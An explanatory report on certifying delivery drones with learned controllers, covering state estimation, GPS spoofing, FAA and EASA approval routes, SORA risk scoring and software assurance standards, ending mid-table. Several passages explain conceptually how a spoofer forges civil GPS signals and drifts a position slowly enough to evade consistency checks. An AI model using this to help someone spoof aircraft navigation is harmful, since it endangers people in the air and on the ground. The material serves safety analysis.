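# Safety certification of unmanned aircraft with learned controllers and GPS navigation

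## The aircraft, its learned controller and its satellite navigation

An unmanned aircraft flies with no pilot on board; most people call the small ones drones. Software does most of the flying, and in a growing number of designs part of that software is a learned controller, a function (usually a neural network) whose behaviour comes from training and not from rules that an engineer wrote. Most drones find their position with a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), of which the American GPS is the best known. Civil GPS signals are open, so a transmitter on the ground can imitate them and cause a receiver to compute a false position, which is called spoofing. Safety certification is the process by which a public authority decides whether an aircraft is safe enough to fly. A learned controller that depends on GPS makes this decision hard because nobody can tell how a network will behave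 by reading its code, as they could with a written rule, and because an adversary may be supplying its input.

An imaginary parcel drone has four rotors and weighs less than 25 kg. It carries a package 8 km from a depot to a customer's garden at 15 metres per second, lowers it, and flies home. Cruising there and back takes about 18 minutes, and the climb, the drop and the landing take two more, so the flight lasts 20 minutes. The operator stays at the depot and cannot see the drone for most of that time, which the industry calls flight beyond visual line of sight. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) names Google's Wing, Amazon Prime Air, Zipline and UPS Flight Forward among the companies that fly or test delivery drones. It also reports that most small drones navigate by GPS alone. Route planning, geofences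 (software boundaries that the drone must not cross), assigned flight corridors and the automatic return home all depend on GPS, according to *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025).

### From measurement to motor

The drone estimates its position mainly from two sensors. The GNSS receiver reports position and velocity, typically a few times a second. The inertial measurement unit, a set of accelerometers and gyroscopes, reports acceleration and rotation far more often. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, requires at least 100 of these readings a second.

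A state estimator blends the two. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, from another open autopilot project, sets out the steps. The software adds up the rotations to get the aircraft's orientation, uses the orientation to turn the measured accelerations into north, east and down, removes gravity, and then adds up acceleration into velocity and velocity into position. Small errors add up too, and within a few seconds the position is too poor to use. So when a GNSS reading arrives, the estimator compares it with the predicted position. The difference is the innovation, and the estimator corrects its prediction by a fraction of it. Along one axis:

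new estimate = prediction + K × innovation, where K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance (the squared typical error) of the prediction, and R is that of the GNSS reading. PX4 gives 0.8 m as an ordinary horizontal error for a standard receiver. If the prediction has a typical error of 0.4 m, K is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.64), or 0.2, and a reading one metre east of the prediction moves the estimate 20 cm east. A forged reading has the same effect. If K stays at 0.2, ten readings with the same false offset move the estimate about 89% of the way to that offset. Estimators usually reject a reading that is too far from the prediction, so a careful spoofer keeps each step small.

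The estimate then goes to the policy, the trained mapping from the aircraft's observations to its commands. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (Panda, 2026) simulates a chain very similar to the parcel drone's. Its policy receives twelve numbers, three each for the nearest obstacle's position relative to the drone, the displacement to the goal, the obstacle's velocity, and the drone's own estimated velocity. It returns three numbers between −1 and 1, which the software scales into a velocity command.

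Panda's policy outputs a velocity command, which conventional control loops then carry out. It replaces the simple position controller that is normally at the top of the cascade and multiplies the position error by a constant to get a velocity. In the cascade described in PX4's *Controller Diagrams*, a velocity controller converts the difference between commanded and estimated velocity into an acceleration, which the next stage converts into a tilt and a thrust. An attitude controller converts the tilt into rotation rates, a rate controller tracks those rates, and an allocation step divides the work among the motors. Panda states explicitly that the policy acts on the estimated state, not the true one. The velocity controller also uses the estimated state, so an estimation error enters the cascade at two points.

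### Where the learning sits

Researchers have put trained networks at several levels of this chain, and the level decides how a GPS error reaches them.

The highest-level controller is a navigation or separation policy that commands a speed and direction, or a next waypoint. *Physics-Aware End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control with Actuator Dynamics* (2026) places most work on learned navigation, path planning and target tracking at this level. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error against a reward, usually in simulation. Panda's reward, for example, increases with progress towards the goal and decreases for collisions, passing too close to other aircraft and jerky commands. His policy first learned to imitate a hand-written one, then trained over 6,000 simulated flights. *Robust Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement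 Learning* (2026) describes the same arrangement on real hardware, with a network in the outer loop and the ordinary attitude and rate controllers kept underneath. This arrangement is appealing for safety because familiar software keeps the aircraft upright, but it does not protect against an incorrect velocity command that is smooth and flyable.

Learning can also replace the inner loops. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a network of only 2,084 parameters that issues motor commands directly, and flew it on ten quadrotors (four-rotor drones) weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg. PX4's *RAPTOR* documents an experimental module that runs this network, and PX4's *Neural Networks* describes an example network that replaces the entire cascade, including allocation. When GPS supplies the position outdoors, a false reading also reaches RAPTOR, because its inputs include position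 and velocity as well as orientation and rotation rate.

The third place is camera perception. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides such networks into a part that interprets the image and a part that plans and steers. *SkyDreamer* (2025) joins everything from camera to motors in one learned system for drone racing, and notes that a neural controller given state estimates beat human world-champion pilots at a 2025 championship. There is now little doubt that networks can fly well. A camera also measures an obstacle's position relative to the aircraft without satellites, but a delivery drone with a camera would still need some way to find its destination.

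The parcel drone has a learned policy that commands velocity, conventional control loops below it, and no camera for avoiding traffic. The policy's training ended before the first delivery, and its parameters do not change in service. In its roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" (static) AI like this from "learning" (dynamic) AI and wants a different assurance method for each. Developers can do the safety work for learned AI during design and validation, according to the roadmap as quoted by Urban Air Mobility News. A system that keeps learning in flight may drift away from what they validated; Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's concern about "ultimately weakening their original safety profile".

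A controller with fixed parameters can still adapt in flight. RAPTOR's parameters are fixed, but Eschmann and colleagues gave the network a recurrent layer, which keeps a short-term memory of recent observations and commands and lets the network adjust to an unfamiliar airframe within milliseconds. Two identical frozen networks of this type can respond differently to the same reading if their last few seconds differed, so they have to be tested on sequences of inputs rather than single inputs.

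### How a receiver finds its position, and how a forger can choose it

GPS consists of 24 or more satellites about 20,350 km up, each broadcasting its own location and the exact time. *How GPS Works*, a poster from the US government's coordination office for satellite navigation, gives the rule for distance: the speed of light multiplied by the time between transmission and arrival. From a satellite directly overhead the signal takes about 68 thousandths of a second. The receiver's own clock is a cheap one, and a clock error of one millionth of a second puts every distance out by 300 m, so the receiver treats its clock error as one more unknown:

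measured distance to satellite i = true distance to satellite i + c × clock error

Here c is the speed of light. Three coordinates and one clock error make four unknowns, so a receiver needs at least four satellites.

Each satellite sends its own code, a sequence of ones and zeros, and the receiver times the signal by generating the same sequence and lining the two up, as the University of New Brunswick explains. The receiver can do this only because the civil codes are public, which means a forger can generate them too. The genuine signals are extremely faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. The forger sets the distances that the receiver measures by adjusting the delay of each imitation signal, and changing a delay by a hundred-millionth of a second changes the measured distance by 3 m. The computed position moves only if the delays differ between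 satellites, because an equal delay on all of them just shifts the computed clock.

A digital signature on the broadcast would make it much harder to forge. Sharifi and colleagues describe authenticated signals as largely unavailable to civil operators. That description fits GPS better than Europe's Galileo, whose open service has carried signed navigation messages since 2025. A receiver must be designed to check these signatures.

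Crude spoofing is easy to notice because the signal power and the reported position jump suddenly. Sharifi and colleagues describe a more sophisticated attack, in which the attacker first matches the authentic signals and then slowly draws the position away. The attack is called stealthy spoofing when the drift is slow or small enough to pass the aircraft's own consistency checks.

Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with noise, so the receiver cannot compute a position. This is dangerous, but the autopilot can clearly detect the loss and follow a prepared response, such as hovering, landing or returning home. Sharifi and colleagues point out that returning home may fail, since it also needs a position. When spoofing succeeds, the receiver keeps delivering position fixes that look normal, so the autopilot does not begin such a response. The autopilot's settings can make spoofing more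 dangerous. In its default mode, PX4 assumes that GNSS is generally reliable. If its estimator has been unable to use the GNSS readings for a while and has no other source of position, it resets its position estimate to match them.

Reflections can produce false distances without an attacker. A signal that bounces off a building travels further than a direct one, so the satellite seems more distant than it is. The errors are usually a few metres, or more among tall buildings, and they change as the drone moves. Flights through a city show how a drone copes with reflections, but they provide little evidence of how it would cope with errors that somebody has chosen for their effect.

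### The same command, safe and unsafe

Suppose the parcel drone is flying north along its route and another drone is flying south at the same height, on a parallel track 20 m to the west. The other drone broadcasts its correct position by radio. The parcel drone's policy has learned to keep 30 m of sideways separation.

With honest GPS, the policy receives "traffic 20 m west" and commands a shift of 10 m east. The two pass 30 m apart.

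Now a spoofer shifts every position the drone computes 30 m to the east. The drone corrects for this apparent error as it would for a gust of wind, and ends up flying 30 m west of its route while its estimate puts it exactly on the route. The other drone is actually 10 m to its east.

| Metres east of the planned route (negative means west) | Honest GPS | GPS shifted 30 m east |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel drone, true position | 0 | −30 |
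| Parcel drone, estimated position | 0 | 0 |
| Other drone | −20 | −20 |
| Relative position that the policy receives | −20 | −20 |
| Command | 10 m east | 10 m east |
| Parcel drone, true position afterwards | 10 | −20 |
| True separation afterwards | 30 | 0 |

The policy receives the same input in both cases and gives the same command. In the second case, that command closes a 10 m gap and causes a collision that the drone would have avoided by holding its course. More training on accurate data could not have enabled the policy to distinguish the two cases, because their inputs are identical.

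The arithmetic follows Panda's definition of the obstacle input: the obstacle's position minus the drone's estimated position, shortened to allow for the obstacle's size. The error remains after the subtraction because only one of the two positions is false. If a spoofer had shifted both aircraft's reported positions by the same amount, the errors would cancel. A camera or radar that measured the gap directly would not contain the error at all. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) notes that spoofing in general works on the radio signal and requires no access to the policy, so the spoofer needs no knowledge of the network. To cause a collision on purpose, the spoofer would need some idea of where both aircraft are, but an arbitrary offset can cause one by chance.

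### The vocabulary of certification

The regulator writes aviation safety rules and grants approvals. In the United States this is the FAA, and in the European Union it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) together with national authorities. An aircraft is airworthy if it matches an approved design and is in good enough condition to fly safely. A type certificate is the regulator's approval of the design itself. If the maker of the parcel drone held one, it would cover the model, and each drone built would have to conform to it. Not every drone needs a type certificate, and the routes to approval differ between the United States and the European Union.

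Rules tend to state a required result, for example that a likely failure must not lead to loss of control, without specifying how an applicant must show it. A means of compliance is a method that the regulator accepts for showing it, such as a particular test, an analysis or a published industry standard. Many such methods have built up over decades for conventional aircraft parts, but far fewer exist for a neural network that commands velocity. This shortage causes much of the difficulty with learned controllers.

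A failure condition is the effect of a failure on the aircraft and on people, graded by severity. Jamming that forces the parcel drone down in an empty field has a mild effect, but a wrong position from the same GPS receiver may have a catastrophic one if it leads the drone into another aircraft or onto a busy road. Severity sets the assurance level, which is the rigour developers must apply when they build and check a function. A function whose failure could kill someone needs more independent review, more testing and more complete records than one whose failure spoils a delivery.

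Assurance levels exist mainly to prevent design mistakes. The encounter above involved no ordinary design mistake. The receiver decoded correctly formatted signals, the estimator weighted them as its equations require, the policy gave the command it had learned, and the motors carried it out. An applicant could develop each function very rigorously and the collision could still happen, unless someone had written a requirement about false signals and found a way to show that the drone meets it.

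## How unmanned aircraft are approved in the United States and Europe

The parcel drone needed a requirement about false signals, and whether anyone writes one depends on how the drone is approved. In the United States, the FAA either certifies the aircraft model or exempts the operator from needing a certified one. Under a rule the agency proposed in 2025, manufacturers would instead declare that their drones meet accepted standards. European authorities first assess the flight, and they decide how closely to examine the aircraft based on the people below and the other air traffic.

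### Type certification as a special class

The FAA has separate airworthiness codes for small aeroplanes, airliners, helicopters and a few other kinds of aircraft, but none for drones. Under federal regulation 14 CFR 21.17(b), the FAA treats an aircraft that fits no code as a special class. It can apply suitable parts of the existing codes or write criteria that it finds equally safe, as Airscope's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Its Policy for the Type Certification* explains.

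The FAA has built its criteria for certifying drones around flight testing. Its *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* calls this the "durability and reliability" process and describes it as the first of its kind in the world. In criteria for one manufacturer, published in the Federal Register (2022), the FAA changed the prefix of every section from "UAS" to "D&R" to reflect its reliance on these tests. Later that year, Matternet's M2, another delivery drone, became the first to earn a type certificate through this process.

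The FAA writes these criteria for one model at a time. The Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) covers Wing's Hummingbird, which closely resembles the parcel drone. The Hummingbird weighs about 15 pounds (6.8 kg), cruises at up to 68 knots (35 metres per second) and stays below 400 feet. It flies over people and beyond the pilot's sight, and one pilot may supervise as many as 20. Wing applied in September 2018 and the criteria took effect in February 2024, so settling what Wing had to show took more than five years.

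Wing must first submit a concept of operations, which describes the intended flights, weather, airspace and population density. It determines the extent of the testing and, later, the operating limits. Wing must then conduct flight tests that include the most adverse combinations of thirteen conditions, including distance, weight, wind, temperature, battery capacity and the number of aircraft per pilot. No failure may lead to loss of control, escape from the permitted area, an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area, or "loss of flight", which includes any collision. Once an aircraft has begun this testing, Wing must report all of that aircraft's flights.

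The Small UAV Coalition, a trade group, asked the FAA not to restart the count of failure-free flight hours after a failure that the applicant had explained and fixed. The agency kept the power to reset the count to zero, depending on how much redesign the fix needs. It also wrote that it "does not expect analytical evaluation to be part of this process". It wants evidence from flying the whole aircraft instead.

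The applicant must test all software that may affect safe operation, control and track every change to it, and record defects. All of this can be done for a neural network. Unlike the software standards for larger aircraft, the process does not call for tracing commands back to written rules, so it is unusually open to learned controllers.

The FAA's tests are also a weak check on learned controllers. Their thirteen conditions suit airframes, batteries and motors, and include neither the position of nearby traffic nor an error in the drone's own position. An applicant who wants approval for avoiding other aircraft must demonstrate that ability by test, but a few staged encounters cover only a small share of the input combinations that a policy with twelve inputs could receive. Engineers can often calculate how a hand-written controller behaves between two tested points, but they usually need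 further evidence for a network.

Retraining a network may change every parameter, including those behind manoeuvres that already passed, whereas an engineer who corrects one line of ordinary code can often show that the rest of the program is unchanged. The criteria have no special rule for retraining, but hours flown with the old network probably should not count in full for the new one.

### What the criteria ask about attack, lost links and lost GPS

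The cybersecurity criterion covers "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions" that could harm the security or airworthiness of the aircraft. Wing must identify and assess the risks and reduce them as necessary. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main pilots' union in North America, wanted tests showing that nobody could break into the radio link between pilot and drone. The FAA replied that this was too specific for general criteria and that the means of compliance would set the level of protection. The criterion arguably covers forged satellite signals too, although sending them does not require breaking into any system.

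Contingency planning here covers only the loss or degradation of the command link. If the link fails, the drone must immediately and automatically carry out a safe predetermined flight, loiter, landing or termination, and the flight manual must describe that action. The parcel drone's predetermined action is to fly home by GPS.

The criterion on probable failures comes closest to spoofing. Wing must show by test that a probable failure does not lead to loss of control or containment, and it must address at least these sources:

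- propulsion
- the command link
- GPS
- flight control components with a single point of failure
- the control station
- any other supporting equipment that the applicant identifies

Each test must take place at the critical phase of flight, with the pilot supervising the maximum number of aircraft.

The list therefore includes GPS failure but not false GPS signals. The FAA does not define a GPS failure in the criterion, and an applicant could agree to test a false position under that heading. But the heading concerns equipment that fails, and during spoofing the receiver works correctly. In reply to a comment on automated landing, the FAA likewise said it wanted protection against "all foreseeable loss, degradation or non-availability of external services, systems, or signals". Those words describe a signal that is missing or poor, whereas a stealthy spoofer provides one that looks good.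 The FAA negotiates the means of compliance, on which the detailed test plan depends, with each applicant in "issue papers", so outsiders cannot easily tell whether any manufacturer has also tested false positions.

Two other criteria would help a little against spoofing. The drone must report the strength and quality of its navigation signals, which could expose a crude spoofer if the pilot noticed, but the pilot may be watching 19 other aircraft. The drone must also hold its planned path within an acceptable navigation accuracy, but a test with genuine signals doesn't show that it would do so with spoofed ones.

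Few American operators have waited for a type certificate. The FAA can exempt an operator from this requirement and attach conditions to the exemption. The operator also obtains an air carrier certificate under Part 135, the rules for small commercial carriers. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) counts seven drone operators with Part 135 certificates. An exemption allows the FAA to ask specific questions about a learned controller but does not require it to, and the answers do not automatically apply to the next applicant.

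### Part 108, the proposed American rule

The FAA proposed Part 108 on 7 August 2025 to replace case-by-case permission with general rules for low-altitude flight beyond visual line of sight. The proposal (Federal Register, 2025) covers both aircraft and third-party traffic services, and has drawn more than a million public comments. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* predicts that it will let qualified operators fly complex missions without individual waivers.

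Operators would need either a permit or a certificate. According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, permits would cover lower-risk operations of limited fleet size, weight and scope, and the agency could issue them promptly. A package delivery permit would cover up to 100 drones, according to DroneLife. A company that wanted to fly more drones would need a certificate, which would bring more frequent and more intense FAA oversight. The parcel drone's operator would probably start with a permit, because its fleet is modest and its drone weighs under 25 kg.

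The aircraft would not need a type certificate. Industry bodies would write consensus standards, and the FAA would decide which to accept as means of compliance. A manufacturer would then design and test its drone to those standards, set its operating limits, and submit a declaration of compliance. The United States has approved light sport aeroplanes in a similar way since 2004.

The wording of the standards is therefore decisive for a learned controller. If an accepted standard tests flight performance but doesn't cover training data, retraining or false inputs, a manufacturer could truthfully declare compliance without examining any of them. The arrangement also has an advantage over special-class certification, because a standards committee that learned how to test learned controllers against spoofing could write the test once, and the FAA could require it of every manufacturer.

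Under the proposal, the FAA would put an operations supervisor in charge and have flight coordinators monitor aircraft that largely fly themselves. Autonomy Global's *U.S. Drone Rules Go Hardline* calls human involvement "more supervisory than tactical" and describes a shift from individual responsibility to assurance of the whole system. Supervision is a poor defence against spoofing because the parcel drone's operator sees a map drawn from the drone's own position estimate, so the map shows nothing wrong.

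According to Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone*, the cybersecurity duties would fall on commercial operators, automated data service providers and manufacturers. Beard (2025), in *Federal Aviation Administration proposes cyber requirements for unmanned aircraft systems through rulemaking*, reports that operators and service providers would base their work on the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and adopt secure-by-design principles. Such measures mainly protect computers and networks from intruders. They would help against somebody who tried to replace the learned policy with an altered copy, but much less against somebody who used a transmitter in a parked car to interfere with GPS signals.

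The dispute over the navigation provisions has centred on how drones and other aircraft would avoid each other. A drone would have to give way to every crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position by ADS-B (a standard radio system that reports satellite-derived position) or a similar device. In the controlled airspace around busier airports, the drone would also have to detect aircraft that broadcast nothing, as the FAA noted when it reopened comments (Federal Register, 2026). Elsewhere, crewed aircraft without such equipment would often have to give way to the drone. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions for aircraft using airports and heliports and for flight over the most densely populated areas.

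A drone could therefore meet much of its duty to give way without sensing the other aircraft, by subtracting its own estimated position from the position that aircraft broadcasts. This calculation led the parcel drone into a collision. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, wants every drone flying beyond its operator's sight to detect aircraft whether or not they broadcast. The association is concerned about fairness and safety for pilots without transmitters, but detecting aircraft with radar or a camera would also keep the GPS error out of the calculation.

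None of these proposed provisions is in force, and the final rule may differ from the proposal on any of them. The FAA sent the final rule to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs on 10 July 2026, and Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted that its substance was not yet public. Congress had set a deadline of 7 December 2026, 16 months after the proposal. The FAA missed it, and the rule was still under review the next morning (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

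### Europe's three categories

The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2019/947 sorts drone flights into three categories by risk. Flights in the open category need no prior authorisation. The drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay within the pilot's sight and generally below 120 m, and drop nothing. Most hobby and camera drones fly in this category. Manufacturers put a class label on new models that meet product requirements, much as they would for other consumer goods. A camera drone may use a trained network to follow a cyclist even if no aviation authority has examined that network.

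The certified category resembles conventional aviation. It covers carrying people, carrying dangerous goods that could harm bystanders in an accident, and flying over crowds with aircraft at least 3 m across. EASA certifies the design. The operator also needs a certificate, and so does the pilot where necessary. A learned controller in this category has to meet software assurance requirements written for conventional code.

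Everything between these extremes belongs to the specific category, including the parcel drone, which flies out of sight. Its operator needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority. Some common flights qualify for a ready-made scenario or a predefined risk assessment. For other flights, the operator does its own risk assessment.

The regulation also defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, whether or not the controller was trained. If the depot can order the parcel drone to land, its flight is not autonomous in this legal sense, even though a neural network chooses every velocity command. The flight would be autonomous if the drone instead ran a hand-written program that accepted no orders.

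### The parcel drone's risk assessment

The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, wrote it and published the current version, 2.5, in 2024. EASA adopted that version in 2025 as an acceptable means of compliance. The operator scores the risk to people on the ground, then the risk to other aircraft, and the two scores determine the rigour required.

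Ground risk depends on the drone's size and speed and on the number of people beneath it. If the parcel drone measures 1.5 m across its rotor tips and crosses suburbs with 2,000 people per square kilometre, it falls in the column for drones up to 3 m and 35 metres per second and the row for fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre. Its ground risk class is then 6. The operator can subtract one point by showing that most people below are indoors under roofs that would protect them, and another by fitting a parachute that makes an impact much less dangerous.

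Air risk runs from class a, where the drone should meet almost no other aircraft, to class d, which is typical of airspace around major airports. Low flight over a built-up area outside controlled airspace starts in class c, but an operator who can show that few aircraft use that airspace may lower the class to b. The air risk class also sets how well the drone must detect and avoid traffic. In the parcel drone, the learned policy performs this task.

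A lookup table converts both classes into a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) between I and VI. Each level corresponds to a tolerated rate of loss of control of the operation. This phrase covers more than a tumbling aircraft and includes a drone that leaves its permitted volume while flying smoothly. For the same parcel drone, the results are:

| Route and precautions | Ground risk class | Air risk class | SAIL | Tolerated loss of control |
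|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb, most people indoors | 5 | c | IV | 1 in 10,000 flight hours |
| The same, with parachute | 4 | c | IV | 1 in 10,000 flight hours |
| The same, with parachute and quieter airspace | 4 | b | III | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Farmland under 50 people per km², with parachute | 3 | b | II | 1 in 100 flight hours |

The network is the same in every row, but the acceptable rate of loss of control is a hundred times higher over farmland than over the suburb.

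The SAIL then determines how strongly the operator must support a list of operational safety objectives. Some concern crew training and procedures. Others concern the design, such as whether a probable failure creates a hazard, whether the maker followed an airworthiness design standard, and whether external services such as satellite navigation are adequate. A declaration is largely enough for low robustness. Medium robustness requires supporting evidence such as test results or analysis, and high robustness requires a check by a competent third party.

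EASA is more involved at higher SAILs. At SAIL V and VI, the design needs an EASA certificate. At SAIL IV, EASA examines the design against the relevant objectives, using its 2020 special condition for light unmanned aircraft, and issues a design verification report. At SAIL III and below, the national authority can usually accept a declaration, although it may ask for EASA's verification. The parachute and the quieter airspace together lower the parcel drone from SAIL IV to SAIL III, so they may also remove the only specialist examination of its learned controller.

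At SAIL III, the operator or manufacturer could consider motor failures and lost links, and declare that no probable failure creates an unacceptable hazard, without considering whether the learned controller might respond badly to a plausible input. At SAIL IV, EASA's engineers can ask the applicant how it knows what the controller will do.

### Can limits on the flight replace assurance of the network?

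Both systems require less proof of safety for a small aircraft on a restricted flight than for an airliner. ALPA urged the FAA to require a failure rate for the Hummingbird's onboard decision-making of about one in a billion flight hours. The agency replied that it had considered the aircraft's size, speed, altitude and operating limits, and could address the risk "without the need for requiring a prescriptive failure rate".

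The case for this view is a multiplication:

deaths per flight hour = rate of loss of control × people per square metre × area struck × chance that a person struck dies

The parcel drone flies over a suburb with 0.002 people per square metre and loses control at the SAIL IV rate of 0.0001 per hour. If a falling drone strikes an area of 10 square metres and kills half the people in it, the expected rate is 0.0001 × 0.002 × 10 × 0.5, or one death per million flight hours. JARUS designed its ground risk model around the same target. The reason control failed does not affect the result, so an operator who keeps the other factors small can tolerate a fairly unreliable network and need not explain how it works.

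This argument is good for ordinary faults. If the policy occasionally gives a bad command at a random moment, the average population density is a good estimate of how many people are below the aircraft. The argument also leads to sensible priorities, because a parachute may save more lives than another year spent analysing a network.

This argument is less convincing for collisions in the air. At its top cruising speed, the Hummingbird has about 4,200 joules of kinetic energy. If a helicopter approaches it head-on at 60 metres per second, the closing speed is 95 metres per second and the energy relative to the helicopter is about 31,000 joules, more than seven times as much. The drone's low speed gives the helicopter's crew little protection, so SORA scores air risk separately. The parcel drone controls that risk partly with the learned policy itself, so the operating limits cannot replace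 confidence in the network here.

Spoofing is a deeper problem because it can change several factors of the multiplication at once. Loss may be nearly certain within range of a transmitter, even if the average rate is one in 10,000 hours. The density of 2,000 people per square kilometre applies only while the drone is over the suburb. If a slow drift takes it over a town centre with 10,000, the risk on the ground becomes five times as high, and the geofence does not detect the drift because it uses the same false position. A parachute that opens when the drone tumbles or falls will not open while it flies level in the wrong direction. One transmitter near a depot could also affect many of the drones operating there, which all run the same policy.

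A conventional autopilot would also follow a false position, but engineers can calculate how a simple position controller responds to an offset and widen the safety margins to match. A learned policy may respond to the same offset by turning towards traffic, as the parcel drone's policy did, so the necessary margin is unknown until someone has measured or bounded that response.

SORA requires the operator to keep a ground buffer around the permitted flight volume. Under its stricter containment requirements, no single failure of the drone, or of an external system that supports it, may carry the drone beyond that buffer. If an authority counted false GPS signals as such failures, and not just lost signals, it would in effect require a way to end the flight that does not rely on GPS.

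Spoofing a drone's GPS does not change its weight or how far its battery can carry it. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second on a 20-minute battery, for example, can travel no more than 18 km through still air. Physical limits like these are sound reasons to ask for less assurance of the learned part. A corridor, a geofence or a population limit is a sound reason only if the drone can still determine its position when its GPS receiver is wrong.

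## Assurance standards for software and for machine learning

Where limits on a flight cannot keep people safe, the approval has to rest partly on the controller itself. Three standards set out aviation's established way of building confidence in software. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes ARP4754B on developing aircraft systems and ARP4761A on assessing their safety. RTCA, a similar body, publishes DO-178C on software. EUROCAE, their European counterpart, publishes the equivalents as ED-79B, ED-135 and ED-12C.

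Neither the FAA's flight-test process for drones nor a SAIL III declaration requires these standards. They are still relevant to the parcel drone because every proposed standard for machine learning builds on them.

### From a hazard to a line of code

The work begins with a functional hazard assessment, which ARP4761A describes. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and ask what happens if each one stops, gives a wrong output or acts at the wrong moment. One of the parcel drone's functions keeps it away from traffic. If that function steers the drone into a helicopter, the people on board may die, so the failure condition is catastrophic. ARP4754B converts the severity into an assurance level from A to E, and DO-178C sets the work that each level demands of software. On large aeroplanes the scale is:

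| Worst failure condition | Assurance level | Tolerated rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178C | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion | 71 | Every statement and branch, and every condition on its own |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 69 | Every statement and branch |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 26 | No minimum |
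| No safety effect | E | No limit | 0 | No minimum |

Engineers can estimate how often equipment will break, but they cannot assign a failure rate to a design mistake, because the mistake is in the product from the start. The assurance level therefore sets how thoroughly developers must look for mistakes.

Suppose a programmer writes the parcel drone's separation rule by hand. The high-level requirement is to keep 30 m from converging traffic. A low-level requirement makes this exact enough to code from by specifying that if the gap is under 30 m and closing, the drone shifts away by 30 m minus the gap. The programmer then writes the line of code. Records link each step in both directions, so a reviewer can start from any line of code and find the requirement behind it, or the reverse.

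Testers write their tests from the requirements. For example, a closing gap of 20 m must produce a shift of 10 m. They then measure how much of the code those tests run. At level A they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests here: a narrow closing gap, a wide closing gap and a narrow opening gap. The measurement is largely meant to expose code that no requirement calls for. If the programmer had left in a line that cancels the shift whenever the battery is at 41%, tests written from the requirements would probably never run it, and the coverage report would list the line as untested.

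Under ARP4754B, designers can also divide responsibility for a catastrophic failure condition between two independent functions. Both can be at level B, or one can be at level A and the other at level C. Designers of learned controllers like the second arrangement because it allows a level C network to fly the aircraft while a simple level A monitor can override it (an architecture called runtime assurance). But the two functions must be independent, and they are not if the network and the monitor both take their position from one GPS receiver, because a single false signal then gives both a wrong position. An engineer doing the common mode analysis in ARP4761A, a search for single events that defeat several protections, should find this dependence.

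SAE International revised both of its standards in 2023 and added the *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* in June 2026 to help people apply the new text. Neither revision solved the problem of assuring trained software.

### Where the chain breaks for a network

SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its statement of concerns, *SAE AIR6988*, compares the existing standards with how developers typically build machine learning. The committee later summarized the gap on one slide of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). People design conventional software for other people to read and audit, and its source code traces to functional requirements. In machine learning, a computer produces the low-level design, which people cannot directly understand or trace to the function's purpose.

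In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, describe how this affects each step of the process. For example, suppose the parcel drone's policy has twelve inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and three outputs. It then has 5,187 parameters, which is small for a neural network.

A high-level requirement such as "keep 30 m from converging traffic" works as well for a network as for a hand-written rule, but nobody can write the low-level requirement that parameter 3,012 should equal 0.17. The examples or simulated flights used in training take the place of low-level requirements, but they only imply the intended behaviour. Traceability also fails, because every parameter contributes a little to almost every command and no requirement explains any single one.

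Coverage loses its meaning for a neural network because the program that runs the network is a few loops of multiplication and addition, and Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can exercise all of it. The stray line about the battery would have shown up as code that no test had run, but a network could have learned equally odd behavior and coverage would still be 100%.

Testing more inputs would not solve the problem. If each of the twelve inputs can take 100 values, there are 10²⁴ combinations, and a computer running a million tests a second would need about 32 billion years to test them all. Testers don't try every input to hand-written code either. They use its branches to choose tests, because the code applies the same rule to all the inputs on one side of a branch, so a few tests can represent the whole group. A network with 128 hidden units has an enormous number of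 these groups, and none of them corresponds to a requirement.

Moving the network from the training computer to the aircraft can also change its behavior. Engineers often convert its parameters to a less precise format so that it runs on a smaller processor. The rounding errors are tiny, but they can reverse a command when the policy is almost evenly balanced between passing traffic on the left and on the right.

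DO-178C still works well for checking the timing, memory use and correctness of the code that does the controller's arithmetic, because that code is ordinary software. A policy with fixed parameters, such as the parcel drone's, also gives the same command every time it receives the same inputs. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, is therefore misleading here when it describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". But the developers lack a reason to expect that command to be a good one.

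### EASA's levels of AI

EASA first classifies an AI system by how much authority people give it. A summary that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September lists four levels:

| Level | Division of work | A drone example |
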